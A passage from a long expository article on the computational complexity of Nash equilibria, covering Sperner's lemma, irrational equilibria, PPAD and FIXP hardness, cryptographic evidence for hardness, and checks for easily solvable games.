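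Every point in that cell is almost fixed. Suppose the cell is δ wide and moving a point by δ moves each coordinate of its image by at most Lδ. At the corner with colour i, f does not increase coordinate i, so at any other point of the cell f can increase it by at most (L + 1)δ. This holds for all three coordinates, and increases and decreases must cancel, so no coordinate falls by more than 2(L + 1)δ. To get an exact fixed point, the proof takes a limit of three-coloured cells from finer and finer subdivisions. A computer can carry out the walk for any one subdivision, but it cannot take the limit.

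The argument works in any number of dimensions. A set of profiles is usually a product of segments, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, so Jiang and Leyton-Brown stretch it continuously onto a single shape of this kind.

The difficulty is the number of cells. Cutting each side of a triangle into k parts gives k² cells, and in d dimensions there are at least kᵈ. The running example has d = 3, so k = 100 gives only millions of cells. A game with thirty actions for each player has d = 58, so k = 10 gives at least 10⁵⁸. A walk need not visit every cell, but the proof does not guarantee that it will be short.

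A cleverer search would not help in general either if it can only evaluate f at chosen points. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* cites a proof that every such method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) gives the best known bound for functions on an n-dimensional cube. Finding a point that f moves by at most ε takes on the order of (L/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ evaluations, and no method can do much better. With n = 20 and L/ε = 10, that is about 10¹⁹ evaluations.

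These lower bounds apply to arbitrary continuous functions, but Nash's map comes from a table of payoffs, which an algorithm may use directly. The Lemke–Howson algorithm uses the table this way for two-player games, and its path-following argument gives a separate, constructive proof that an equilibrium exists. However, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou also showed how to turn a discretised version of Brouwer's problem into a three-player game, so a fast method for games would give a fast method for finding approximate fixed points of any function that a small program describes. This result is central to the case, based on a class of problems called PPAD, that no fast general method for finding equilibria exists.

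An approximate fixed point can also be far from an exact one. Suppose a single player has two actions, A worth 1 and B worth 0.999. If the player always chooses B, Nash's map shifts less than 0.001 of the probability to A, yet the only equilibrium is to always choose A. A player's regret can also be much larger than the movement under the map. In the slow example above, at d = 1/1000, the map changes d by about one millionth, but the row player's regret is 1/1000.

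### Equilibria that cannot be written as fractions

When Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou call Nash's proof nonconstructive, they mean that it gives no efficient procedure for finding an equilibrium. The word could also mean that an equilibrium has no exact finite expression, or that no algorithm can find one. These are separate claims, and whether they are true depends on the number of players and on what kind of numbers the payoffs are.

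Two-player games with whole-number payoffs always have an equilibrium made of fractions because the equilibrium conditions are linear once we fix the supports. With three players, the payoff of each action involves products of the other two players' probabilities, which is how irrational numbers enter Nash's poker game. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, found a simpler case with two actions per player and payoffs of 0, 1 and 2. Let x, y and z be the probabilities that the three players give to their first actions. Orzech and Rinard rule out every equilibrium in which a player chooses one action for certain, so each player must be indifferent between both actions. This gives three equations:

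2y − yz = 1, x + 2z − xz = 1, and 3xy = 1.

Eliminating x and y leaves z² + 3z − 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is z = (√13 − 3)/2, or about 0.303, so the game's only equilibrium has irrational probabilities.

Every three-player game with two actions per player and whole-number payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using whole numbers, ordinary arithmetic and square roots. But Orzech and Rinard constructed a four-player game, with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, whose only equilibrium has probabilities that solve equations of degree six and cannot be written this way, even if roots of any order are allowed.

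The equations can be much larger than that. Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, proved that for every n ≥ 4 there is an n-player game with two actions each whose only equilibrium requires polynomials of degree !n, the number of ways to rearrange n objects so that none stays in its place. The degree is 9 for four players and 44 for five. For ten players it is 1,334,961, although the game's payoff table has only 10,240 entries. The degree is this high because each player's indifference equation contains every probability except the player's own. All the coefficients of these polynomials are nonzero, so leaving out zero terms saves no space. Orzech and Rinard gave the statement to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which outlined a proof that they then checked and wrote out in full.

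An algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium of any game with whole-number payoffs if it may specify each probability by an equation and an interval that contains only one of its solutions, such as z² + 3z − 1 = 0 with z between 0 and 1. It can go through the possible supports and solve a system of polynomial equations and inequalities for each, though this may take extremely long. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) concludes from examples like those above that no finite algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium in general, but this is true only if the algorithm must write the probabilities as fractions or with roots.

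An ε-equilibrium whose probabilities are all fractions always exists, even when the exact equilibria involve irrational numbers. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that rounding an exact equilibrium to a fine enough grid of fractions keeps every player's regret below ε.

### Payoffs that are arbitrary real numbers

If the payoffs may be any real numbers, no algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in every game. Pauly (2009), in *How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?*, showed that this is true even for games with one player. An algorithm cannot read all the digits of a real number, so suppose it receives a sequence of approximations to each payoff, the n-th within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. It outputs a similar sequence for each probability.

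Suppose a single player chooses between action A, worth 0, and action B, worth t. The player must choose B with probability 1 if t is positive and with probability 0 if t is negative. If t is zero, any probability will do. Now suppose the algorithm receives the approximations 0, 0, 0, … for t. It must output the probability of B to within 1/4 after reading only finitely many of them, and those could also have come from a tiny positive or a tiny negative t. An output of 1/2 or less is wrong for the positive t, where the probability must be 1, and an output above 1/2 is wrong for the negative t, where it must be 0.

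A further difficulty with two-player games is that solving them can require dividing by a number without knowing whether it is zero. Pauly considered a version of matching pennies in which the column player pays the row player a when both choose their first action, b − a when both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If 0 < a < b, the column player chooses the second action with probability a/b in equilibrium, so solving such games means dividing a by b. Pauly proved that even a device for picking the best of several actions would not make this division possible when b might be zero.

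This obstacle arises because a game may have several equilibria and the algorithm has to choose one. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, proved that an algorithm does exist for games with a unique equilibrium, for any number of players. The obstacle has little to do with running time, since Pauly's game is zero-sum, and zero-sum games with whole-number payoffs are the easy case to compute.

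They also proved that a machine can solve every game if it may erase its output and start again finitely many times. It follows that a game with computable payoffs always has an equilibrium with computable probabilities, even though no single algorithm finds one for all games. Nash's map for such a game therefore has a computable fixed point, which is not true of every computable continuous map. Crook and Pauly cite a 1963 result by Orevkov, who constructed a computable map of the square to itself that moves every computable point. By Brouwer's theorem the map has fixed points, but no program can generate the digits of their coordinates.

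Random guessing helps only partly, because no algorithm can both detect every wrong guess eventually and have a computable lower bound on its chance of success. According to Crook and Pauly, one kind of randomised algorithm always detects a wrong guess eventually but has no such bound. Another kind has a bound that depends only on the size of the game, but it may stop producing output without warning.

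One can find an ε-equilibrium even when payoffs are irrational by rounding each payoff to a fraction within ε/4 of its true value and finding an ε/2-equilibrium of the rounded game. Rounding changes each expected payoff by at most ε/4 and each regret by at most ε/2, so the result is an ε-equilibrium of the original game. How long this takes depends on how fast one can solve games whose payoffs are fractions.

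## Why no fast general method is expected

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method that works for every game or proved that none exists. A proof that none exists would also settle a major open problem by showing that P is not equal to NP. Complexity theorists have proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, which includes finding approximate Brouwer fixed points. A fast method for every game would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, so the argument against one depends on PPAD containing hard problems.

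### Why NP-completeness does not fit

Computer scientists usually argue that a problem has no fast method by proving that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. They often start from satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Megiddo and Papadimitriou noticed in the 1980s that this approach almost certainly fails for equilibria.

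A reduction from satisfiability to the equilibrium problem would consist of two fast programs. The first would turn a formula into a game. The second would take any equilibrium of that game and return either values that satisfy the formula or "none" if there are no such values. If the formula were unsatisfiable, the game would still have an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, and the second program would have to return "none" for it. That equilibrium would therefore be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. We could check the proof by building the game, confirming that the equilibrium is valid, and running the second program.

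Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability that anyone could check quickly. The values that satisfy a formula are a short proof that it is satisfiable. But for an unsatisfiable formula with n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of values to rule out, and nobody knows a kind of proof that stays short for all such formulas. If one existed, NP would equal a class called co-NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

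The argument uses only the facts that an equilibrium always exists and that we can check a proposed one quickly. (With three or more players, "equilibrium" means "ε-equilibrium" throughout.) *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* remarks that NP-complete problems seem to owe much of their difficulty to the possibility that there is no solution. The argument does not apply to questions about equilibria whose answer can be "no", such as whether one exists with a certain total payoff, and many of these questions are NP-hard.

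Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave the name TFNP to the class of all search problems with guaranteed, checkable solutions. No problem, including the equilibrium problem, is known to be the hardest in TFNP, partly because no algorithm can decide, from a program that checks solutions, whether every instance has one. In 1991 Papadimitriou instead introduced smaller classes that group problems by the reason a solution must exist. For equilibria, the reason is the one behind Sperner's lemma, that a path with a beginning must also have an end.

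### End-of-Line and PPAD

End-of-Line turns that reason into a computational problem. The vertices of a graph are all the strings of n bits. Given a vertex, a circuit S returns a candidate successor and a circuit P returns a candidate predecessor. The graph has an arrow from x to a different vertex y if y = S(x) and x = P(y). Each vertex therefore has at most one arrow in and at most one out, so the graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated points. The string of zeros has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

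Here is an example with three bits.

| x | S(x) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | 111 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 110 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 110 | 000 |
| 110 | 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 111 | 010 |

Drawn out, the graph has two paths and a cycle:

- 000 → 101 → 110 → 011
- 010 → 111
- 001 → 100 → 001

There are three correct answers: 011, 010 and 111. The last two are on a separate path that doesn't contain the string of zeros. Every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. The string of zeros is an end but not a correct answer, so the number of correct answers is always odd and therefore never zero.

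With three bits, we can write out the whole table. With a hundred bits, S and P might still fit on a page, but the graph has 2¹⁰⁰ vertices, or about 10³⁰. The path from the string of zeros may run through most of them. A computer that took a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to follow such a path to its end.

A long path doesn't by itself make an instance hard. If S adds 1 to x until it reaches the string of ones, the path visits every vertex, but anyone who reads the circuit can see where the path ends. A fast general method would need a shortcut that works for every pair of circuits, including those that scramble the order of the vertices as thoroughly as a cipher would.

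PPAD (short for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs") is the class of problems with guaranteed solutions that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time. A reduction consists of two fast programs. One converts an instance of the problem into an instance of End-of-Line, and the other converts any end of a path that solves that instance into a solution to the original problem. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it. To prove that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, one has to reduce it to End-of-Line and also reduce End-of-Line to it.

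### From a game to a path

The walk in the proof of Sperner's lemma is already close to End-of-Line, with the cells as vertices and each cell leading to the next through a door. End-of-Line also needs a direction, because S and P must distinguish forwards from backwards given only one cell. In the triangle, the colours supply this direction. A walk that enters its first cell with colour 1 on its left and colour 2 on its right will have them on the same sides at every later door. The circuits can therefore compute from a cell's colours which door leads on and which leads back.

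*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* does this for games by using a path-following algorithm of van der Laan and Talman. The algorithm divides the set of profiles into small cells and labels each corner of a cell with one player's action. Among all players' actions that have positive probability at that corner, it chooses the one whose probability Nash's map lowers the most. The path begins at a single cell, next to the profile where all players choose their first action. Any other end is a cell whose corners together carry all the labels of at least one player.

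Nash's map hardly moves the points of such a cell. For each of that player's probabilities, there is a corner where the map doesn't increase it. The corners are very close together, so none of these probabilities can rise much anywhere in the cell, and since they must add up to 1, none can fall much. No other player's probabilities can fall much either, because each label marks the largest fall among all the players.

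The proof also has to bound how much regret can remain at a point that the map moves only slightly. The regret can be on the order of the square root of the movement, as in the slow example earlier, so the grid must be very fine. For two players with three actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formulas in the proof require 432 million divisions per side to guarantee regrets of at most 0.01. The grid then has nearly 10³⁴ points, but four 29-bit coordinates are enough to name each one, and End-of-Line allows a graph this large with names this short.

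So a fast method for solving End-of-Line would also find equilibria quickly. This half of the proof is less surprising than the other because it follows Nash's own proof.

### From a path to a continuous map

The other half works in the opposite direction from Nash's proof. It starts from an arbitrary End-of-Line instance and constructs a game whose equilibria can be used to find the ends of paths. The first stage encodes the paths in a continuous map from a cube to itself.

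The construction divides the cube into cubelets, 2ⁿ⁺⁴ along each side, and runs a line through the cube. For each vertex of the graph, it places one short segment near one edge of the cube and another near a second edge, and joins them with a bent line. Wherever the graph has an arrow, another bent line joins the two vertices' segments. Three dimensions provide enough room to do this without any two parts of the line coming close to crossing.

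The map moves the centre of each cubelet by one of four small displacements: (α, 0, 0), (0, α, 0), (0, 0, α) or (−α, −α, −α). It moves each point between the centres by a weighted average of the displacements at neighbouring centres. If the four displacements have weights a, b, c and d, the average is α(a − d, b − d, c − d), which is zero only if all four weights are equal. A fixed point can therefore occur only where all four kinds of cubelet meet.

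Most cubelets get the push (−α, −α, −α). Those along three of the walls get inward pushes instead, and those that touch the line get only the three positive pushes, arranged around it like insulation around a wire. All four kinds of push meet only at the ends of the line, where the insulation stops, except at the line's beginning at the string of zeros, where the insulation merges with the walls.

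In the three-bit example, the cube has 128 cubelets along each side. Measured in cubelets, the four kinds meet at just three points:

- (3, 34, 125), where the path from 000 ends at 011
- (18, 3, 3), where the other path starts at 010
- (3, 66, 125), where that path ends at 111

Anyone who found the first point could recover the answer from its middle coordinate, since (34 − 10)/8 = 3, which is 011 in binary. A computer can find the push in a given cubelet by running S and P on just one or two vertices, so a small circuit can describe the whole map even though the line may be exponentially long.

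### Gates made of players

The next stage turns the map into a game with many players, each with two actions, 0 and 1. A player's mixed strategy is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of action 1. The probabilities of three players give the coordinates of a point in the cube. The other players form small groups that work like the gates of a circuit. In equilibrium, one player's probability in each group must equal the result of some arithmetic on the others'.

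The addition gate has two input players, a and b, an output player c and a helper w. The helper's payoffs are as follows.

| | Neither a nor b plays 1 | One of them plays 1 | Both play 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w plays 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **w plays 1, c plays 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **w plays 1, c plays 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output player c earns 1 for choosing a different action from w, and 0 for choosing the same one.

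Let a, b and c also stand for the three players' probabilities of playing 1. The helper expects a + b from action 0 and c from action 1. Suppose c were greater than a + b. Then w would always play 1, and the output player, who wants to differ from w, would always play 0. That would make c zero, which is not greater than a + b. Now suppose c were less than both a + b and 1. Then w would always play 0, the output player would always play 1, and c would be 1 after all. The only possibility left is

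c = min(a + b, 1).

For instance, if a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, then c = 0.7. The helper is indifferent between its two actions at c = 0.7, and must play each half the time to keep the output player indifferent too. If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the helper expects a payoff of 1.3 from action 0 and at most 1 from action 1, so it plays action 0 and c = 1.

The gate does not depend on the payoffs of a and b. Other gates can therefore determine those payoffs, which allows the output of one gate to be the input of another. In a well-supported ε-equilibrium, a stricter kind of ε-equilibrium, c is within ε of the correct value.

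The other gates need only small changes to the helper's payoffs. If w earns 1 from action 0 only when both inputs play 1, the output is the product ab. If a instead adds to w's payoff from action 0 and b subtracts from it, the output is a − b, or zero when b is larger. Similar gates multiply by a constant or copy a number.

These gates can extract a coordinate's binary digits, run the circuit for the map on them, and add the resulting push to the coordinate. A copy gate then forces the coordinate player to play the new value. In equilibrium, the old and new values are the same player's probability, so the push must be zero. The three coordinate players' probabilities then give a point at an end of the line.

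Reading the digits is delicate because a gate has to compare the coordinate with 1/2 to find the first digit, and no comparison gate can be reliable when the two numbers are equal. If the gate outputs 0 for every number just below 1/2 and 1 for every number just above it, then both outputs are possible at 1/2, because a limit of equilibria is an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou solve this by evaluating the map at many points packed closely around the coordinates and averaging the pushes. Only a few of these points can fall on a boundary, so their faulty values hardly affect the average.

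### From many players to two

The game now has a player for every gate and helper, but each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou compressed it into a game with a fixed number of players. Each new player acts as a lawyer for a large group of the old ones, choosing both a client and an action for that client. A side game with large payoffs, similar to matching pennies, makes each lawyer choose each of its clients with equal probability. Old players who affect one another's payoffs need different lawyers.

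A 2005 proof showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Within months, Chen and Deng, and separately Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, extended the result to three players, and Chen and Deng then extended it to two. The two-player result was unexpected. Several researchers had conjectured that two-player games would be easy, because those with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities and methods similar to linear programming work on them. The number of players was already known to matter little once there were at least three, because Bubelis had shown in the 1970s how to convert a game with any number of players into one with three. According to *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, nobody followed up on his result for three decades.

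Two lawyers can be enough, but only if the proof avoids multiplying one probability by another. In a two-player game, a payoff can only depend on one client of each lawyer at a time. The addition gate fits this restriction, with one lawyer representing w and the other a, b and c, because w's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from a, b and c, and c's payoff depends only on w. The product gate does not fit, because w's payoff depends on a and b jointly.

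These constructions need a very small ε because the cubelets are exponentially narrow and reading a coordinate's digits involves doubling it repeatedly, which also doubles any error. They left open whether a method could run in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. Chen, Deng and Teng showed in 2006 that no such method exists unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. They replaced the finely divided three-dimensional cube with one that has only eight divisions per side but a number of dimensions that grows with n. This cube still has exponentially many cells, but each cell is wide. They concluded that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete even when ε is as large as one over some polynomial in the number of actions. Their proof does not cover a fixed ε such as 0.01.

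### Exact equilibria and FIXP

PPAD covers exact equilibria for two players, but only ε-equilibria for three or more, since the exact probabilities may be irrational. In 2007 Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for the exact problem. It contains the problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's map uses only these operations, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP, and they proved that it is FIXP-complete for three or more players. If the function may multiply variables only by constants, and not by each other, the class shrinks to PPAD. The same restriction separates two-player games from three-player ones.

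FIXP matters even when a few correct decimal places are enough. An ε-equilibrium has small regrets, but it may be far from any exact equilibrium. Suppose we want a profile in which every probability is within, say, 0.1 of its value in some exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that for three players, finding one is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots of whole numbers with another whole number. This comparison can be difficult because the two values can agree to a great many decimal places, and at the time it was not known to be even in NP. For this reason, almost all practical work on games with three or more players aims for small regret rather than closeness to an exact equilibrium.

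### How strong the case for hardness is

PPAD-completeness shows that equilibria are hard to compute only if PPAD itself is hard. If P equals NP, equilibria are easy to find, because an answer to End-of-Line can be checked by running the circuits S and P a few times. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and does not expect AI to settle it soon. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that equilibria are hard to compute, since PPAD could be easy while satisfiability is hard. Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument makes it unlikely that an ordinary reduction from satisfiability will close this gap.

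The oldest evidence against a fast general method is that people have looked for one since the 1950s without finding it. PPAD-completeness adds to this evidence because a fast method for equilibria would also solve problems that topologists and economists have worked on separately, such as computing approximate Brouwer fixed points. But long failure is weaker evidence than it was before October 2026, when AI systems refuted the 27-year-old exponential time hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, which many experts had missed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithm's running time as 2^(c · n log log n/√(log n)) for a constant c. This is only slightly better than exponential and far from polynomial, so it does not make PPAD easy.

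Lower bounds for restricted methods are firmer because they are theorems. One is the earlier exponential bound on methods that only evaluate a map at chosen points. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) extends this from the worst case to typical instances of a certain kind. The paper assumes that everyone can query the same completely random function. It describes a fast way to generate PPAD problems from this function and proves that any solver limited to polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of solving them. Whether such problems exist had long been an open question.

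Neither theorem covers a method that reads the circuits or the payoff table. This can matter a lot, because a zero-sum game also gives rise to a Brouwer map, but linear programming solves the game fast by working on the payoffs without evaluating the map. In practice, cryptographers replace the random function with a concrete hash function, but a solver can then study the hash function's code, so the theorem no longer applies. According to Fleming and colleagues, it is still open whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the random function in their proof.

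### Hard instances from cryptography

Evidence from cryptography applies even to methods that read the circuits. The idea is to build an End-of-Line instance whose solution would reveal something that is hard to compute under a cryptographic assumption.

Repeated squaring is a good example. It starts with a number x and a large number N whose prime factors are secret, then replaces x with the remainder of x² after division by N, T times in a row. The assumption is that without the factors of N, no method is much faster than doing the T squarings in order. The squarings can form a path in which each vertex holds a step number, the value at that step, and a short proof that the value is correct. Finding the end of the path gives the result of all T squarings, and T can be larger than any polynomial.

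A solver might look for a false end, made of a wrong value with a proof that happens to pass the check, so the proofs must be infeasible to forge. End-of-Line also needs a circuit that computes the previous step, but undoing a squaring is as hard as factoring N. Storing a few earlier values along with the current one solves this problem, because the rest can be recomputed from them. The number of stored values needs to grow only with the logarithm of T.

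*No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews constructions of this kind from the past decade. Most combine one of the assumptions below with others. The last column accounts for the attacks that AI systems and cryptographers found in 2026.

| Assumption | Task that should be hard | Early December 2026 |
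|---|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Find the unknowns in linear equations modulo a number, each slightly wrong | Stands in its unstructured form |
| Short integer solution (SIS) | Find small whole numbers that solve linear equations modulo a number | Stands in its unstructured form |
| Repeated squaring | Get the result of T squarings in far fewer than T steps | Stands for ordinary computers |
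| Decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) | Tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g, given gᵃ and gᵇ | In doubt for elliptic curves |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | Tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing | Depends on how one builds it |

LWE and SIS are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic has found a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind current encryption standards use for efficiency. When the number of structured components is fixed, the algorithm runs in time nᴼ⁽ˡᵒᵍ ⁿ⁾, which is only a little more than polynomial. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The PPAD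 constructions can use unstructured lattices.

Others have adapted the 3-SAT algorithm to attack cryptography directly. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written up by ChatGPT, presents such an attack with an exponent of roughly n/√(log n). An attack like this does not refute the "subexponential hardness" that some of the PPAD constructions assume. The assumption is that for some fixed δ above zero, possibly quite small, no attack runs in time 2 to the power nᵟ, and for large n, n/√(log n) is bigger even than n⁰·⁹⁹.

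The position of DDH is less clear. It concerns powers of an element g in some group, most popularly an elliptic-curve group, and anyone who can compute discrete logarithms in the group can solve it. According to *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, researchers in Bochum posted a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in late October. The US National Security Agency then warned of recent discoveries that weaken some systems in use. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says that these are elliptic-curve systems and that RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, is unaffected. Until someone publishes the attack, it seems unwise to count elliptic-curve DDH as support for the hardness of PPAD, though one can also state the assumption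 for other groups.

PPAD is hard if even one of these constructions rests on true assumptions, because a polynomial-time method for finding equilibria would break all of them. If the assumptions about elliptic curves failed, the constructions based on unstructured lattices and repeated squaring would remain. A large quantum computer could factor N and use the factors to shortcut the repeated squaring, so the evidence that equilibria are hard even for quantum computers comes mainly from lattices.

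The cryptographic evidence also has weaknesses. Nobody has derived the hardness of PPAD from one-way functions alone. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography needs at least them. Nearly all the constructions also produce a special type of instance, with a single path and a counter that rises along it, like the step number in the squaring example. A fast method for this type would remove most of the cryptographic evidence, although PPAD could still be hard. The theorem of Fleming and colleagues is the first average-case hardness result for PPAD that does not go through this type. They also proved that in their random-function world, polynomially many queries are enough to solve instances of this type, if computation between queries is not counted.

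The games these constructions produce are also unlike any that arise in auctions or card games. Their payoff tables encode thousands of gates that check cryptographic proofs. The evidence is good that no fast method works for *every* game, but we can conclude little from it about the games people want to solve.

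## Recognising games that are easy to solve

Some classes of games have fast methods, so it is worth checking for them before running a general solver. The running times below are for a game with m rows and n columns.

| Check | Cost | What success gives | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | About 2mn comparisons | An equilibrium | Row 1, column 1 |
| Zero-sum or potential game in disguise | On the order of mn steps | One linear program, or a guaranteed pure equilibrium | Neither |
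| Action dominated by another action | Up to mn(m + n) comparisons | A smaller game with the same equilibria | None |
| Action dominated by a mixture | One small linear program per action | A smaller game with the same equilibria | None |
| Rank one after rescaling | A series of linear programs | One equilibrium in polynomial time | Yes |

Although it isn't the cheapest check, deleting dominated actions is a sensible first step because it leaves a smaller table for all the others.

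### Dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy of the same player earns more whatever the opponents do. It is never a best response, so no equilibrium uses it. Deleting it creates no new equilibria either, since no player would gain by switching to it.

The dominating strategy may be a mixture. Suppose row 2 of the running example gave the row player payoffs of 1 and 4 instead of 2 and 5. Row 1 gives 3 and 3, and row 3 gives 0 and 6, so neither beats row 2 in both columns. But an even mixture of rows 1 and 3 gives expected payoffs of 1.5 and 4.5, so it dominates row 2.

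As Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, point out, a single linear program settles whether any mixture dominates a given action. For row k, it is:

maximise δ subject to Σ pᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ aₖⱼ + δ for every column j,

where p is a mixed strategy over the other rows. Row k is strictly dominated exactly when the largest δ is positive. With the altered payoffs, the largest δ for row 2 is 1/2. With the original ones it is −1/2, so row 2 stays.

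One deletion can make others possible. In the altered game, column 2 is better than column 1 only against row 2. Once row 2 is gone, column 1 gives the column player 3 against either remaining row, while column 2 gives only 2 or 1, so we can delete column 2. Row 1 then gives the row player 3 and row 3 gives 0, so we can delete row 3. Only row 1 and column 1 are left, and they form the altered game's only equilibrium. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that strict elimination leads to the same reduced game whatever the order of the deletions.

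An action is weakly dominated if another strategy never earns less and sometimes earns more. Deleting such actions can remove equilibria, and the order of deletion can affect which ones remain.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Row 2 weakly dominates both other rows. If we delete row 1 first, column 2 weakly dominates column 1, and deleting column 1 leaves only outcomes with payoffs (2, 1). If we delete row 3 first, column 1 weakly dominates column 2, and deleting column 2 leaves only outcomes with payoffs (1, 1). Both kinds of outcome are equilibria of the full game, but each order of deletion eliminates one kind.

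Weak elimination never creates new equilibria, so it is still safe for someone who needs just one equilibrium. However, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether some order of deletions removes a given action is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (2009) shows that this is true even if the game has only three different payoff values, but that the question is easy for zero-sum games.

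### Pure equilibria

You can find all the pure equilibria by marking the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row. A cell with both marks is an equilibrium. In the running example, the row player's marks are at row 1, column 1 and at row 3, column 2. The column player's marks are at row 1, column 1; row 2, column 2; and row 3, column 1. Only row 1, column 1 has both marks, so it is the only pure equilibrium.

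This often works on random tables. If the payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, each cell gets the first mark with probability 1/m and the second with probability 1/n, so there is one pure equilibrium on average. About 63% of large random games have at least one. Mehta (2014), in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, cites a result by Bárány and others that nearly all large random games have an equilibrium with supports of only about two actions each. But games that people design for a purpose are not random, and many, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium.

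### Zero-sum games in disguise

Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change that player's best responses. Neither does adding a number to all of the row player's payoffs in one column, because the row player has no control over the column. Similarly, adding a number to all of the column player's payoffs in one row doesn't change the column player's best responses. Sometimes these changes turn a game into a zero-sum game, which one linear program can solve.

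There is a simple test for this. For each row i and column j, compute

aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₁ − a₁ⱼ + a₁₁

from the row player's payoffs, and the same figure from the column player's. Numbers added to a whole row or column cancel out. The game is zero-sum in disguise exactly when the column player's figures are the row player's figures multiplied by one fixed negative number. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, give an algorithm that tests for this and finds the zero-sum game in time proportional to mn. Earlier methods took on the order of m³n³ or m²n steps.

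The following game passes the test.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 1 | 4, 9 |
| **Row 2** | −2, 4 | 6, −2 |

The row player's figure is 6 + 2 − 4 + 3 = 7 and the column player's is −2 − 4 − 9 + 1 = −14, so the fixed number is −2. Subtracting 5 from the row player's payoffs in column 2, subtracting 7 from the column player's payoffs in row 1, and then halving all the column player's payoffs gives the zero-sum game [3 −1; −2 1] solved earlier, so the equilibrium is again (3/7, 4/7) and (2/7, 5/7). It would be hard to guess from the table that the game reduces to a zero-sum one, since both players prefer row 1, column 2 to row 1, column 1.

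The running example fails the test because no single number turns the row player's figures for rows 2 and 3 (3 and 6) into the column player's (5 and −1).

Strictly competitive games are a narrower class, in which no change of strategies by both players can help one without hurting the other. Some textbooks treated these games as strictly more general than zero-sum games, while others repeated Robert Aumann's remark that they are zero-sum games with payoffs measured in different units. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, found no earlier proof of this remark and gave two. Every such game becomes zero-sum if we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number and then add a constant to each of that player's payoffs. The test above therefore covers this class.

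### Potential games

A potential game has a single function of the players' actions, called the potential, that rises whenever one player switches actions and raises their own payoff. If players make such switches one at a time, the potential keeps rising, so they never return to an earlier combination of actions. There are finitely many combinations, so the process must stop, and it can only stop at a pure equilibrium.

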